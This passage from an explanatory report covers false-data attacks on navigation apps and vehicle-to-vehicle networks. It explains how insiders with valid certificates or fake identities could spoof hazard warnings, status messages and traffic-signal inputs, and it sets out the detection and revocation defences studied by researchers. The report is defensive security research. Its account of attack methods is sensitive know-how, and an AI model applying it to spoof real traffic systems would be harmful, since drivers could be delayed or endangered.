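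Checking how closely the phones were packed could have helped. Cars in a standing queue take up about seven metres each, so 99 of them would fill roughly 700 metres of a single lane, while Weckert's phones all fitted in one cart. A service that counts each tight cluster of phones as one vehicle would correctly handle both the cart and a bus full of passengers using Google Maps, which looks much the same.

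### Checking the phone and its position

Device attestation is a signed statement from a phone's hardware or operating system that the phone is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. It makes simulated drivers more expensive, since each one would have to run on a real phone or get past the check. But, as Tavori and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove where the phone is. All of Weckert's phones would have passed the check.

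Location attestation goes further by verifying the phone's position. Some researchers have proposed putting tamper-proof location hardware in phones, and others have proposed confirming the position through nearby Wi-Fi points or cell towers. Wang and colleagues thought such schemes impractical for Waze because they would require modifying phones or equipment across entire countries.

The Technion team was more hopeful about mobile carriers, which already know which antenna serves each phone. The team proposed that Waze require a working phone number at registration and give unverified users much less weight. It also proposed comparing a phone's reported position with the antenna that carries its signal, at random times to keep the cost down. An attacker would then need many SIM cards and the equipment to run them near the target road, and could no longer work from another country. Ben Sinai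 and colleagues considered this the most secure of their options because the evidence comes from outside the app.

The first proposal resembles Waze's text-message check in 2016, which the Santa Barbara team got past. The second is stronger, but an antenna can serve a whole neighbourhood, so the carrier often couldn't tell whether a phone was on the congested road or the one beside it. The second proposal also wouldn't have exposed Weckert's cart, because his phones really were on the street.

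### Google Maps after the handcart

In 2022 Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, published *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps*. The paper examined fake users on Google Maps, where the Santa Barbara team's false Waze jams had not appeared. Software ran these users, so an attacker would not need a cart of phones or to be in the street.

In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) later estimated how much such an attack could delay other drivers. They used a traffic simulator because testing on real drivers would have been unethical. Their model covered a day of traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles, half of them following a simulated navigation app. Fake users equal to 3% of the app's real users raised average travel time by up to 20%.

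That figure is probably near the upper end for a service like Google Maps, because the simulated app had no filter against false data and no record of normal traffic to compare it with. For drivers who avoided the targeted roads, the researchers measured only the part of the trip that changed, so the delay would be a smaller share of a whole journey. The attack had less effect when more real users were on the targeted roads, which agrees with the Santa Barbara results.

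Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had measures to prevent or detect fake users. This seems to conflict with Waze's 2016 statement that it had added safeguards, and with the text-message check that the Santa Barbara team tested. The services may just keep their defences private, as companies often do to avoid helping attackers, in which case outsiders can't judge whether the defences work.

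Fake business listings on Google Maps are a related problem. Google said in 2017 that it caught 85% of them before they appeared, partly by requiring extra verification when a business moved implausibly far. That figure can include only the fakes that Google eventually found. A new listing can also wait for a check, whereas information about a traffic jam is useful to drivers only if it appears on the map within minutes.

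KTH lists a 2024 paper by Eryonucu and Papadimitratos on detecting fake users by verifying that they are present. Eryonucu has since worked on stopping fake users at registration, in a project called ARGUS. NSC's 2025 project *Detecting Sybil and Fake Users in mobile crowdsensing systems* aimed to use Sweden's Berzelius supercomputer to train a machine-learning system to detect them.

### Street cameras as a second source

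Tavori and colleagues at Columbia University argue that any defence based only on phone reports is limited, because the attacker controls some of the phones. Corroboration has to come from a source the attacker can't control in the same way. They used New York City's traffic cameras, which produce low-resolution still frames. Software can count the vehicles in these frames.

Their system compares those counts with congestion levels that the navigation company TomTom derives from GPS data. For each camera, it learns how the two normally vary together. If the GPS data show more congestion than expected from the vehicle count, the system adds up the excess over time and raises an alarm when the total passes that camera's threshold.

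The team tested this on recordings from Manhattan from April 21 to 29, 2025. It raised the congestion level from April 26 onwards, but only in its own copy of the data, so no driver saw anything false. Congestion ran on a scale from 0 (free-flowing traffic) to 1 (a standstill). An increase of 0.01 triggered an alarm at only 18.8% of the 223 cameras, but 0.05 triggered one at 91.5% and 0.10 at about 99%. On a street where traffic normally flows at 25 miles per hour, an increase of 0.05 means a drop of little more than one mile per hour, so a false jam like the one in Haifa would stand out clearly.

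However, the system waits for a lasting mismatch to avoid reacting to brief camera glitches, so a false jam that lasts 20 minutes might end before it raises an alarm. The team also left out 42 of the 265 usable cameras because their unstable feeds could cause false alarms. A city that adopted the system would have to repair those cameras or do without them.

Where a camera is missing, the system can check whether nearby cameras also show heavy traffic. In about 97% of the median camera's busy periods, at least one of the five nearest cameras was busy at the same time or just before. This agreement was weaker near bridges and tunnels, where the relevant camera may be in another borough.

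An attacker could still tamper with cameras or bring real vehicles to the street, but that generally requires being there in person or breaking into the city's equipment. The larger limitation is camera coverage. Manhattan has more than 200 working traffic cameras, while a rural road like those where one simulated car was enough to create a jam may have none.

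## Signed hazard messages between vehicles

On a rural road with no traffic camera, another car may be the only source of information about a hazard. Cars with V2X radios can warn one another directly, and they sign each warning with a valid certificate, so an outsider can't create fake drivers as easily as the university teams did on Waze. Europe's published rules for its hazard message, the DENM (Decentralized Environmental Notification Message), are detailed enough to show how much protection the signatures provide.

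### From trigger to expiry

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets the format for hazard messages. Under its *Decentralized Environmental Notification Service* (2024), a car sends a message when its software detects an event such as black ice. Roadside units can also send them, including on behalf of a traffic control centre. Each new event gets an identifier that combines the sender's temporary ID with a sequence number, so receivers can tell a repeat from a new warning.

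After a header, the message has up to four blocks of data. The management block gives the event's identifier, position and detection time, the type of sender, and how long the sender expects the event to last. The situation block gives the type of hazard and the sender's own rating of the information's quality. The location block describes at least one path by which traffic approaches the hazard, so a receiver can compare it with its own path to work out whether it is heading there. The optional fourth block holds details for particular cases, such as the outside temperature in a weather warning.

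ETSI distinguishes hazards at a known position from hazards somewhere within an area. A broken-down vehicle or a lane closure gets a "relevance zone", which is an exact point or stretch of road, and receivers may feed it into automated driving functions as well as the driver's display. An animal on the road gets an "awareness area", which receivers may use to prepare, for example by alerting the driver. An autonomous vehicle can do more with a precise report, but a false report can be equally precise.

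If the sender can't estimate how long the hazard will last, the warning stays valid for 600 seconds after detection. The sender can repeat the message for cars that arrive later, update it when something changes, and cancel it when the hazard ends. ETSI also describes an optional function that lets cars relaying the message store it and resend it if the sender stops transmitting, which helps when the sender is a broken-down car whose radio has failed. The same function could keep a false warning circulating after its sender has left.

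If another car reaches the spot and finds that the ice has melted, it can send a negation, which tells receivers that the hazard is over. ETSI leaves the conditions for sending a negation to other specifications. Receivers drop the original warning only after verifying that the negation is trustworthy, because a false one would hide a real hazard. On quiet roads, corrections would be as slow as they are on Waze.

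Warnings of emergency braking last for seconds, because their purpose is to prevent pile-ups. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research organisations, gives the rules in *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Dangerous Situation* (2026). A car sends the warning when its emergency brake lights are triggered. It may also send the warning when it is moving faster than 20 km/h and has braked harder than 7 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It then sends an update every tenth of a second until the braking ends.

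Each of these messages covers a radius of less than 500 metres and is valid for two seconds. The rules don't let anyone cancel or negate it before it expires. The quality rating runs from 0 to 3, and only a car that has measured the hard braking itself may use 3.

### What the signature proves

A car in this system holds a long-term enrolment certificate, which identifies it to the authorities, and a stock of short-lived pseudonym certificates, which it uses to sign its broadcasts. If the authorities deactivate the enrolment certificate, the car can't obtain new pseudonym certificates. North America's version is the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), and Europe's is the CCMS. European, American and Australian officials compared existing designs in 2013 and proposed a common framework, according to a 2020 study by ETSI.

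In Europe, public and private bodies may run their own root authorities under one shared policy, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021). Each root authority vouches for all the certificates beneath it.

Each certificate also lists the hazards that its holder may report. ETSI's current scheme has a yes-or-no entry for each of 28 types, including crashes, roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles. A receiver accepts a signed warning only if the sender's certificate permits that type. An authority could therefore withhold the roadworks permission from private cars, and receivers would then reject false roadworks warnings from an insider in a private car. But a permission doesn't prove that the car can detect the hazard.

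A valid signature on a hazard message proves that the certificate covers this type of warning, but an insider's false warning still passes the check. False warnings from other causes can pass too, according to *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from 5GAA, an association that works on connected cars. A criminal can use stolen certificates, an intruder can alter the software in a genuine V2X unit so that it signs false data, and an uncompromised car's GPS receiver can stop working in a tunnel.

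### Changing pseudonyms, and one car posing as many

Cars broadcast their position between one and ten times a second. If a car signed all those status messages with the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could record where it went. Cars therefore use pseudonyms, and ETSI requires vehicles with privacy protection to change these temporary IDs over time.

A car that changes its ID must also change the identifiers of any hazards it is still reporting. A receiver that has stored the car's black ice warning may then get the same warning under a new identifier, and if it counts senders, it could mistake one car for two. For emergency braking, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium avoids this by having the car block certificate changes while the trigger conditions last.

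A larger problem arises when several of a car's certificates are valid at the same time. An honest car with 20 certificates for the same week switches between them, using one at a time, but an insider could use all 20 at once and appear to be 20 cars. 5GAA warns that such a Sybil attack could fill a road with ghost vehicles or distort reputation scores.

The authorities could prevent this by issuing certificates whose validity periods never overlap. But if each certificate lasted a week, an eavesdropper could follow the car all week. With five-minute certificates, a three-month supply would contain about 26,000, compared with 260 at 20 a week.

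ETSI's 2020 study surveyed proposed ways of recognising one car behind many names. In one scheme, roadside units can tell that certificates belong to the same car because they share a common hash (a short code computed from the data). In another, each car collects signed timestamps from the roadside units it passes and broadcasts them. One real car can follow only one path, so a group of supposed cars with nearly the same timestamps is suspect. These methods would make it harder to pose as many cars, but they would also let roadside operators or eavesdroppers do some of the tracking that pseudonyms are meant to prevent.

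The radio signal itself can help reveal fake cars without identifying anyone. If ten cars claim to be spread along 300 metres of road but all their signals arrive from the same direction, one transmitter is probably sending them all. Signals from honest cars on a straight road would also arrive from similar directions, though, and ETSI cautions that the way radio waves travel limits the accuracy of such measurements.

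### Checking a message that has a valid signature

Misbehaviour detection is the search for false content in correctly signed messages. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium describes a four-step process from SCA, a French research project that ended in 2020. Cars check the messages they receive and report suspicious senders to a central authority, which investigates and decides how to react.

Most of the checks apply to status messages. Plausibility checks examine a single message, and consistency checks compare a message with the sender's previous one or with messages from other cars. The list below gives the main checks, with invented examples of messages that would fail them.

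| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Range | A car claims to be 3 km away, but the receiver's radio reaches only 1 km |
| Position | A car claims to be inside a building |
| Speed | A car claims to be moving at 500 km/h |
| Position against speed | A car claims 25 metres a second but has moved 2 metres in a second |
| Position against heading | A car claims to be heading north but its positions move east |
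| Overlap | Two cars claim the same patch of road |
| Sudden appearance | A car first appears 30 metres ahead on an open motorway |

The receiver can also use a Kalman filter to predict the sender's next position from its earlier positions and speeds, and check the new message against that prediction.

Honest cars fail some of these checks. A car that has just left an underground car park appears suddenly, and one whose GPS is a few metres off may seem to be in a building. SCA therefore developed a version that accounts for the margin of error in each status message. It gives a score from 0 (certainly implausible) to 1 (no sign of a problem) instead of a pass or fail. The original checks are faster to compute but treat a small GPS error the same as an impossible position.

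The car then has to combine the results. It could report a sender after one failed check or add up results over several messages. SCA compared such rules with machine-learning methods in a simulator. Some of the machine-learning methods performed slightly better, but they took about 800 times as long to run and needed training data that would not exist in the early years of deployment.

The consortium concluded that fixed rules were probably more suitable for the time being. Under the rule it singled out, each car decides for itself how long to distrust a sender, depending on how serious the failure was. Cars don't share these judgements, so a sender can't use many identities to rig a vote. But the security software doesn't automatically block messages from a distrusted sender, so each safety application decides whether to ignore them.

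### A hard stop that the sender's own messages contradict

A warning of emergency braking is relatively easy to check, because the sender's status messages should show the car slowing down. Suppose a car reports emergency braking at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) with a quality rating of 3, and keeps updating the warning for two seconds. If the warning is true, the car braked harder than 7 metres per second squared for at least half a second before the first message and has kept doing so, so its speed after *t* seconds should be at most 25 − 7*t* metres a second. But its status messages show a steady 25 metres a second.

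| Time since first warning | Speed if the warning is true (m/s) | Speed in status messages (m/s) | Gap in position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 s | at least 28.5 | 25 | – |
| 0 s | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | at most 21.5 | 25 | at least 0.9 |
| 1 s | at most 18 | 25 | at least 3.5 |
| 2 s | at most 11 | 25 | at least 14 |

The car's status messages from the half-second before the warning already contradict it. The car should have slowed by at least 3.5 metres a second in that time, but the messages show no change. A receiver that has stored them can check this immediately. At ten messages a second, it would have about five to compare, but at one a second it might have none.

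A receiver without them has to wait. Half a second after the warning, the speeds differ by at least 3.5 metres a second, much more than an ordinary speed sensor's error, but a following car at the same speed will have covered another 12.5 metres. The problem takes longer to detect from positions, because after half a second they may differ by less than a metre, and GPS error is often larger than that.

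The receiver should compare speeds only over the period that the updates cover. If a driver brakes hard for half a second and then releases the pedal, the warning is true even though the car's speed levels off afterwards.

A failed check shows that the messages disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The braking report may be false, or the car may be braking while a fault freezes the speed in its status messages. A sender whose messages are false but consistent will pass the check. The receiver then needs evidence of its own, such as a radar measurement showing that the car ahead is not slowing down. It cannot make that measurement if a truck hides the sender, which is also when a true warning would be most valuable.

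### Hazards that are harder to check

The same method can extend to other hazards. ETSI's 2020 study cites proposals to compare a sender's later behaviour with its warning. A car that reports a blocked road should be near the blockage and then change its route, so driving straight through would contradict its warning. This evidence may arrive too late for the first cars that receive the warning, but it can help later ones and anyone investigating the sender.

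Other hazards barely affect how the sender moves. A car that reports an animal on the road may drive on once the animal has gone. Some researchers have therefore proposed that cars accept a warning only after enough other cars confirm it. ETSI describes this as effective in a dense network with an honest majority. Many country roads meet neither condition, because so few equipped cars pass that a single insider could outnumber the honest ones.

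In 2020 ETSI described the published detection methods as scientific investigations rather than the results of practical use and field trials. A year later the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium noted that most of the basic checks used cars' movement data. Its evaluation left out roadside units, which also send hazard messages, and it said nobody had assessed how well the proposed checks would work on these units.

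Researchers at Qualcomm, which makes V2X chips, have analysed the security of newer V2X services one at a time. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) covered messages in which a car lists the objects its sensors have detected. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) covered messages that cars use to coordinate manoeuvres, and noted that standards bodies had no misbehaviour specifications for such advanced services.

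Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues then turned to the hazard message in *V2X Misbehavior in Decentralized Notification Basic Service*, published in the *Proceedings of the 2024 Cyber Security in CarS Workshop*. As in the earlier papers, the threat is an insider who sends "authenticated but wrong data". All three papers offer standards bodies "considerations for standardization". A common specification matters because a car from one manufacturer has to recognise a false warning from another manufacturer's car and report it in a form the authority can use.

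The rules already set the speed and deceleration that justify a braking warning, so a standard could also set how far the sender's status messages may depart from those figures before a receiver reports the sender. For black ice or an animal on the road, the sender's movements provide no such figures, so a standard would have to rely more on sensors and other witnesses.

### Reporting a sender and revoking its certificates

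A car that suspects a sender can report it to a misbehaviour authority, which is part of the certificate system. Reports needn't arrive immediately, so the car can store them until it has a connection. Under SCA's requirements, the reporting car signs the report with its current pseudonym certificate and encrypts it. The report must contain enough evidence for the authority to repeat the failed checks and get the same results.

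Two standards now cover misbehaviour reports. ETSI's TS 103 759, still a draft in 2021, specifies a reporting service for Europe. In the United States, a 2020 IEEE standard provided a way to upload reports but no format for them. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (J3287, 2024) supplies a general format and specifies what a report should contain for each kind of misbehaviour.

The misbehaviour authority compares all the reports about a sender and classifies it as malicious, faulty or genuine. To act on the result, it has to link the sender's pseudonym to a car or find another way to block the car. SCA split this work between authorities. The misbehaviour authority asks the bodies that issued the certificates for help, and the enrolment authority puts the car on an internal blocking list without revealing its real identity. If the car is malicious, the enrolment authority refuses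 its further certificate requests. If the car is faulty, the authority only suspends it until the manufacturer or operator has investigated.

### The wait before revocation takes effect

When authorities refuse a car new certificates, the ones it already holds stay valid. The first release of Europe's certificate policy required only this approach, called passive revocation, and let cars load certificates up to three months ahead. If a car downloads a three-month supply at once and the authorities block it at a random moment, it will have about six and a half weeks of valid certificates left on average. If it tops up its supply every week, it will have nearly three months left. The authorities also need time to collect and investigate reports before they block the car.

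Active revocation can be faster. The authorities send every vehicle a list of revoked certificates so that it can ignore messages signed with them, though a list protects only the vehicles that have received it. The American Connected Vehicle project's framework, as ETSI describes it, distributes such lists. In 2021 the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium wrote that ETSI's security standards did not support these lists, and that V2X units already on the road would be unable to process them.

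European researchers have proposed a broadcast that orders a misbehaving car's security hardware to delete its certificates and keys. This could end the car's access within moments, without every other vehicle having to store a list of revoked certificates, but the order has to reach the car. The researchers formally verified parts of one version's security.

Even the fastest of these methods takes effect only after a false braking warning has expired. Revocation can stop an insider from sending false warnings again a month later, but in the first two seconds the cars behind the sender can rely only on their own checks.

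### Honest senders under suspicion

False accusations are hard to avoid because dishonest cars are probably rare. If a million cars included 100 insiders, and the checks flagged 99% of the insiders and 0.1% of the honest cars, the authority would receive reports about 99 insiders and about 1,000 honest cars. About ten out of eleven suspects would be innocent. Stricter thresholds would flag fewer honest cars but miss more insiders.

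Some honest cars would still send false data because their sensors are broken. Other vehicles should ignore that data until somebody repairs the car, but the owner has done nothing wrong. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) therefore proposes matching the response to the severity of the misbehaviour, with options that include software updates and control of certificates. Revoking a car's certificates also deprives other road users of its true warnings. If a car with a faulty speed sensor can still detect ice reliably, banning all its messages could cause others to miss hazards.

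A dishonest car can also falsely accuse an honest one. 5GAA calls this a slander attack and warns that a sender with many identities could make it look as though several witnesses agree. SCA's evidence requirement gives some protection. An accuser can't forge the victim's signature, so the authority can check an alleged contradiction in the victim's own signed messages. But if the accuser reports that its camera showed an empty road where the victim reported a crash, the authority has to rely on the accuser's sensors and honesty.

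Holding reporters accountable would discourage false accusations, but 5GAA notes that reporters must not lose much more privacy than cars that never report anyone. If reporting exposed a driver's movements or could bring a penalty for an honest mistake, fewer cars would report, and insiders would be harder to find.

### How far Europe, the United States and China have got

Europe's rules for sending hazard messages are well established. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium did not change its emergency-braking rules in any of the nine releases from July 2022 to July 2026. Misbehaviour reporting is less advanced. The first release of the European certificate policy did not require it, and in 2021 the consortium called for later versions to add it, so that cars enrolled under different root authorities could report one another. Large-scale field tests of the more advanced detection methods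 had begun by then but had not produced enough results to judge those methods.

In the United States, the Department of Transportation set up a trial version of the SCMS in 2016 to support connected-vehicle pilot projects. A separate organisation, SCMS Manager, took over setting policies for wider use in January 2021. SAE's 2024 standard then gave American V2X systems a common format for misbehaviour reports, but it doesn't show how many cars send these reports or whether an authority acts on them.

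China's plans gave local bodies a larger role. In January 2021 CAICV, an industry alliance for connected vehicles, proposed local misbehaviour authorities, run by carmakers or local administrations, under a single global one. Cars would report simple protocol errors, such as an expired certificate, only to the local authority. More serious reports, of implausible content such as a false hazard warning, would go to both levels, and police or vehicle regulators could help remove offenders from the road.

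## Simulations of vehicles that obey false messages

Misbehaviour detection is meant to prevent crashes, but a detector's success rate doesn't show how many crashes it prevents. A false message can pass every check and do no harm because the receiving car has no reason to act on it, and a message flagged two seconds late may already have caused a collision. To measure the harm, researchers have to let simulated vehicles act on false messages. Until recently most researchers simulated only the messages and the checks, but in November 2026 a Canadian team published a simulation in which the vehicles also obeyed the messages.

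### Datasets for testing detectors

Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), at Ulm University in Germany, released *VeReMi*, the first public dataset for comparing detectors of false messages. They simulated traffic in Luxembourg with five kinds of false position report. They varied the share of attackers (10%, 20% or 30%) and the amount of traffic, and repeated each combination five times, which gave 225 runs of 100 seconds. Earlier teams had usually built their own simulations and kept them private, so it was hard to tell whether one detector was better than another or had just faced easier attacks.

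The dataset stores every message that each simulated vehicle received and which ones were false. A researcher runs a detector over the stored messages and counts its errors. The detector can't affect the vehicles' movements, because they are already recorded. Van der Heijden and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits detection but not response. For example, it can't directly test a car that keeps a longer distance once it detects an attack.

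*Simulation Framework for Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Networks* describes F2MD, which simulates more of the process, from the checks inside a car to the car's report to an authority. Researchers used F2MD to generate *VeReMi Extension* (2020), a dataset with more kinds of attack and realistic sensor errors.

The Qualcomm researchers who studied false object lists then built *VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023), a platform with 68 attacks on North American status messages. Some of the attacks target two safety applications, which warn of hard braking ahead and of a collision at a junction. The researchers illustrated how a car might brake on a false warning, but they measured only how well the attacks could be detected. On 37 of the 68 attacks, their best detector scored at least 80% on both precision (the share of flagged messages that were false) and recall (the share of false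 messages that it flagged). It did poorly on 25. Some of the simulated attackers sent false messages only now and then, which makes them harder to catch than the attackers in VeReMi and F2MD, who send them constantly.

*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest dataset, which uses a model of Ingolstadt with city streets and motorways, 15 types of attack and 20% of vehicles attacking. The team simulated the traffic with honest messages and altered the recorded messages afterwards, so other researchers can add a new attack without repeating a simulation that takes a lot of computing. But because the false messages were added later, the vehicles in the recording can't react to them.

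Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno, who studied vehicles driving in close formation, noted that researchers test standalone detectors offline on simulated recordings. They argued that a full safety system also needs an emergency procedure that starts when the detector finds something. A few simulators had let vehicles react before 2026, but in narrower settings. One simulated a convoy of three vehicles, and others mainly covered junctions.

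### Letting the vehicles react

Gaber and colleagues, at Queen's University in Ontario and Canada's National Research Council, connected a traffic simulator to a radio simulator so that each affected the other. The traffic simulator, SUMO, updates every vehicle's position and speed ten times a second. Vehicles normally report these once a second in status messages, and the software falsifies the attackers' messages before they go out. The radio simulator calculates which vehicles receive each message.

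In some of the receiving vehicles, a safety application then decides whether the message calls for a change of speed. SUMO carries out the change, and the vehicle includes its new position and speed in its next status message, which other vehicles may act on in turn. Researchers call such a simulation a closed loop because of this feedback. Each simulated hour took three to four hours to run.

The reacting vehicles had three applications. One matched the vehicle's speed to that of the vehicle that appeared to be ahead, one responded to hazard messages about emergency braking, and one checked for conflicts at junctions. If they set different speeds, the braking application took priority, then the junction application.

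Of the scenario's 1,870 vehicles, 374 (a fifth) were attackers, 150 reacted to messages, and the remaining 1,346 drove by the simulator's ordinary rules. The team wrote 76 attack profiles and sorted them into nine groups by what they falsified or disrupted. It ran the simulation eleven times, once with no attacks (the benign run), once with each group, and once with all nine together. The routes, attackers, reacting vehicles and random seeds were the same in every run.

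| Run | Attack profiles | Reacting vehicles that obeyed false data | Collisions | Collisions involving a vehicle then obeying false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 5 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 7 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 6 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning | 19 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle size | 18 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed or outdated data | 3 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
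| Excess messages | 3 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 7 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on safety applications | 8 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| All nine groups | 76 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

### Which differences mean something

False speeds caused the most collisions, 105 against 66 in the benign run, an increase of 59%. If collisions were independent events with the same underlying rate, two runs of about 66 would typically differ by 11 or 12 by chance. Every other attack run, whether higher or lower, is within that margin of the benign run. The four attack runs with fewer collisions than the benign run are therefore not evidence that false messages make roads safer, as Gaber and colleagues also point out.

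In the speed run, 17 collisions involved a vehicle that was acting on false data at that moment. The other 88 did not, but that is still 22 more collisions than in the whole benign run. Some of the extra collisions may have happened because a misled vehicle disturbed others, and some may have involved a vehicle whose false command had just expired. Part of the difference may also be chance.

The number of messages mattered less than their content. In the run with excess messages, attackers sent about twice as many as in most other runs. In that run, 69 vehicles obeyed false data, the most of any run, but none collided while doing so.

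The team also counted near misses, in which two vehicles would have collided within 1.5 seconds if they had carried on as they were. The benign run had 794. The run with false vehicle sizes had 861 and the run with all nine groups had 859, though both had the same 66 collisions as the benign run. By the same rough estimate, chance could easily produce a difference of 40, so an increase of about 65 is only weak evidence of extra danger.

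False reports of emergency braking, the attack analyzed in the previous section, led to only five changes of speed in the run on safety applications and two in the combined run. Nearly all the experiment's effects came from status messages, so it shows little about how dangerous false hazard messages are.

In one simulated collision, a stationary car falsely reported that it was moving at 46 metres a second (166 km/h). The car behind it was almost stationary, but its following application used the report to set a target speed of 18 metres a second. The car accelerated and two seconds later hit the stationary car at 6.6 metres a second (about 24 km/h).

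### A second vehicle, misled by a true message

In the run with all nine groups, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Vehicle A received this message and began to move, with a target speed of 1.16 metres a second, about walking pace. A's next status message truthfully reported that it was moving. Vehicle B received that message less than a second after A had received the false one, set a target speed of 2.79 metres a second and also started moving. During the recorded sequence, B based its speed commands only on A's genuine messages.

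Neither A nor B was an attacker, and A's message would have passed the misbehaviour checks described earlier. A would have signed it with a valid certificate, its contents were physically plausible, and a camera on B would have confirmed that A was moving. Revoking the attacker's certificates wouldn't have affected the message. B had correct information about A, but the message didn't include the reason A had moved.

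People also pull away at a junction because the car in front has started, so a misled vehicle can influence human drivers who have no radio to receive messages. The same thing could happen with braking. If one car brakes on a false report and three more brake behind it, another vehicle that counts four braking cars has evidence of only one report. It still has to slow down, because four braking cars are a hazard whatever the cause. This makes the first vehicle's decision especially important, since everyone behind it has to respond to what it does.

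The sequence is a single low-speed example, and Gaber and colleagues report no collision from it. They do not estimate how often such chains occur or how far they spread.

### What the design leaves out

The team switched off message security, so vehicles neither signed messages nor checked signatures. This makes little difference for an insider who lies about their own car, but on a real network an attacker would need a certificate for each false identity.

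SUMO normally limits a vehicle's speed so that it can stop behind the vehicle ahead. The team disabled this check in the reacting vehicles whenever an application was controlling their speed, presumably because it could have overridden the application's commands. With the check on, the car in the example above would almost certainly not have hit a stationary car directly in front of it. The reacting vehicles also followed messages without the check in the benign run, which may explain why that run had 66 collisions in an hour, far more than 1,870 real vehicles would have.

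The reacting vehicles also had no cameras, radar or lidar to check messages against, and no misbehaviour detection, which the team plans to add. A simple check might have caught the false speed. If the attacker's reported position was true, two messages a second apart would have shown that a car claiming 166 km/h hadn't moved. But the car behind would have received only about two messages in two seconds.

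The results come from one traffic scenario and one set of random seeds, so different seeds could give somewhat different totals. A real road is also unlikely to have one attacker for every four honest vehicles.

The experiment shows that a vehicle can crash if it lets unchecked radio messages control its speed and one of them is false, and that the effects can reach vehicles that received nothing false. It cannot show how often either would happen to a real autonomous vehicle. The collision figures are a poor guide to the risk for a robotaxi with working lidar, which would detect a stationary car in front of it whatever that car reported. The simulation is closer to real conditions when the vehicle can't see the sender, such as behind a truck or at a junction with a blocked view.

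In both recorded sequences, the false message made a vehicle speed up. A vehicle that used unconfirmed messages only to slow down would have avoided both. False reports of braking could still mislead it, but slowing down needlessly is usually less dangerous than speeding up towards another car.

### One car and a set of traffic lights

Messages can also affect people without radios by changing traffic lights. In 2018, researchers at the University of Michigan studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets the lights at a junction using the positions and speeds that cars report. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it had cut total delay by 26.6%.

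In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) simulated one car with valid credentials sending false data to I-SIG, a system that controls traffic signals using data from connected vehicles. In the worst case with the default settings, total delay rose by 68.1%. If drivers at an ordinary junction lose 100 hours a day in total, I-SIG would cut this to 73.4 hours, but the false data would raise it to 123.4, leaving drivers worse off than without I-SIG.

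The team then modelled a real junction, using an hour of traffic it had filmed there. With the default settings, delay rose by between 46% and 67%, depending on how many cars had radios. When the system planned further ahead and only half the cars had radios, delay rose by 193%. Queues for the left turn spilled into the other lanes and blocked a whole approach to the junction. During one such jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute, although their drivers had received no false message and were just waiting at the lights.

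The system was vulnerable for two reasons. Its roadside computers were too slow to plan as far ahead as the algorithm was designed to, and the shorter plan gave too much weight to a single car's data. When few cars have radios, the system uses their data to estimate where the other cars are, so a false message also distorts that estimate. With radios in every car and the longer plan, one car sending false data added only 4.8%.

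Chen and colleagues therefore proposed faster roadside computers, along with algorithms that remain reliable while few cars have radios. They cite a Department of Transportation estimate that this period could last 25 to 30 years. They also proposed comparing cars' messages with data from sensors that an attacker doesn't control, such as cameras or the vehicle detectors already under the road at many junctions.

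Four years later, several of the same researchers repeated the attack at Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test site, with simulated traffic and real V2X radios. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles*, found that one false vehicle per signal cycle increased average delay by 8.7% to 23%. They considered it difficult to cause a crash this way because separate safeguards in the signal equipment prevent conflicting green lights. They knew of no real attack on such a system, largely because these systems were still in development.

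Their defence adds a third check to the plausibility and consistency checks described earlier, which tests whether a car's whole path resembles those of other cars. The team designed its false vehicles to pass the first two checks. In the examples the team shows, the third check still caught them because they slowed down with nothing close in front of them. The third check missed a false vehicle that drove normally, but that vehicle wasn't meant to affect the lights.

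Research on signal security now also covers the controllers' own software. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) reports 17 security-related flaws in three controllers whose code is public.

Shen, Wan and colleagues followed up the suggestion about roadside sensors in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, using them to estimate how far the system should trust each car. A traffic camera sees about 100 metres, but the radio reaches more than 300, so the camera can't check every car that sends messages. Inside the camera's range, their detector compares each car's messages with what the camera sees. Beyond it, the detector works outwards from the cars it has already checked, using models of how drivers follow one another to estimate where the next car should be.

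The defense then recalculates the signal plan without the most suspicious car, to see how much that car's messages had changed the delay. In simulations of two kinds of attack, it caught at least 95% of attacks with a false positive rate below 7%, according to the team's project page, *V2I Defense*.

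## A reputation system tested against patient liars

The camera-based defense for traffic signals rates each car by comparing its messages with what roadside sensors detect. Where there are no sensors, a receiver can give the sender a reputation score based on how its earlier reports turned out. The score helps only if past honesty predicts future honesty, and a patient liar can tell the truth for months to earn a good score and then use it for one damaging lie.

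### Scoring a sender's record

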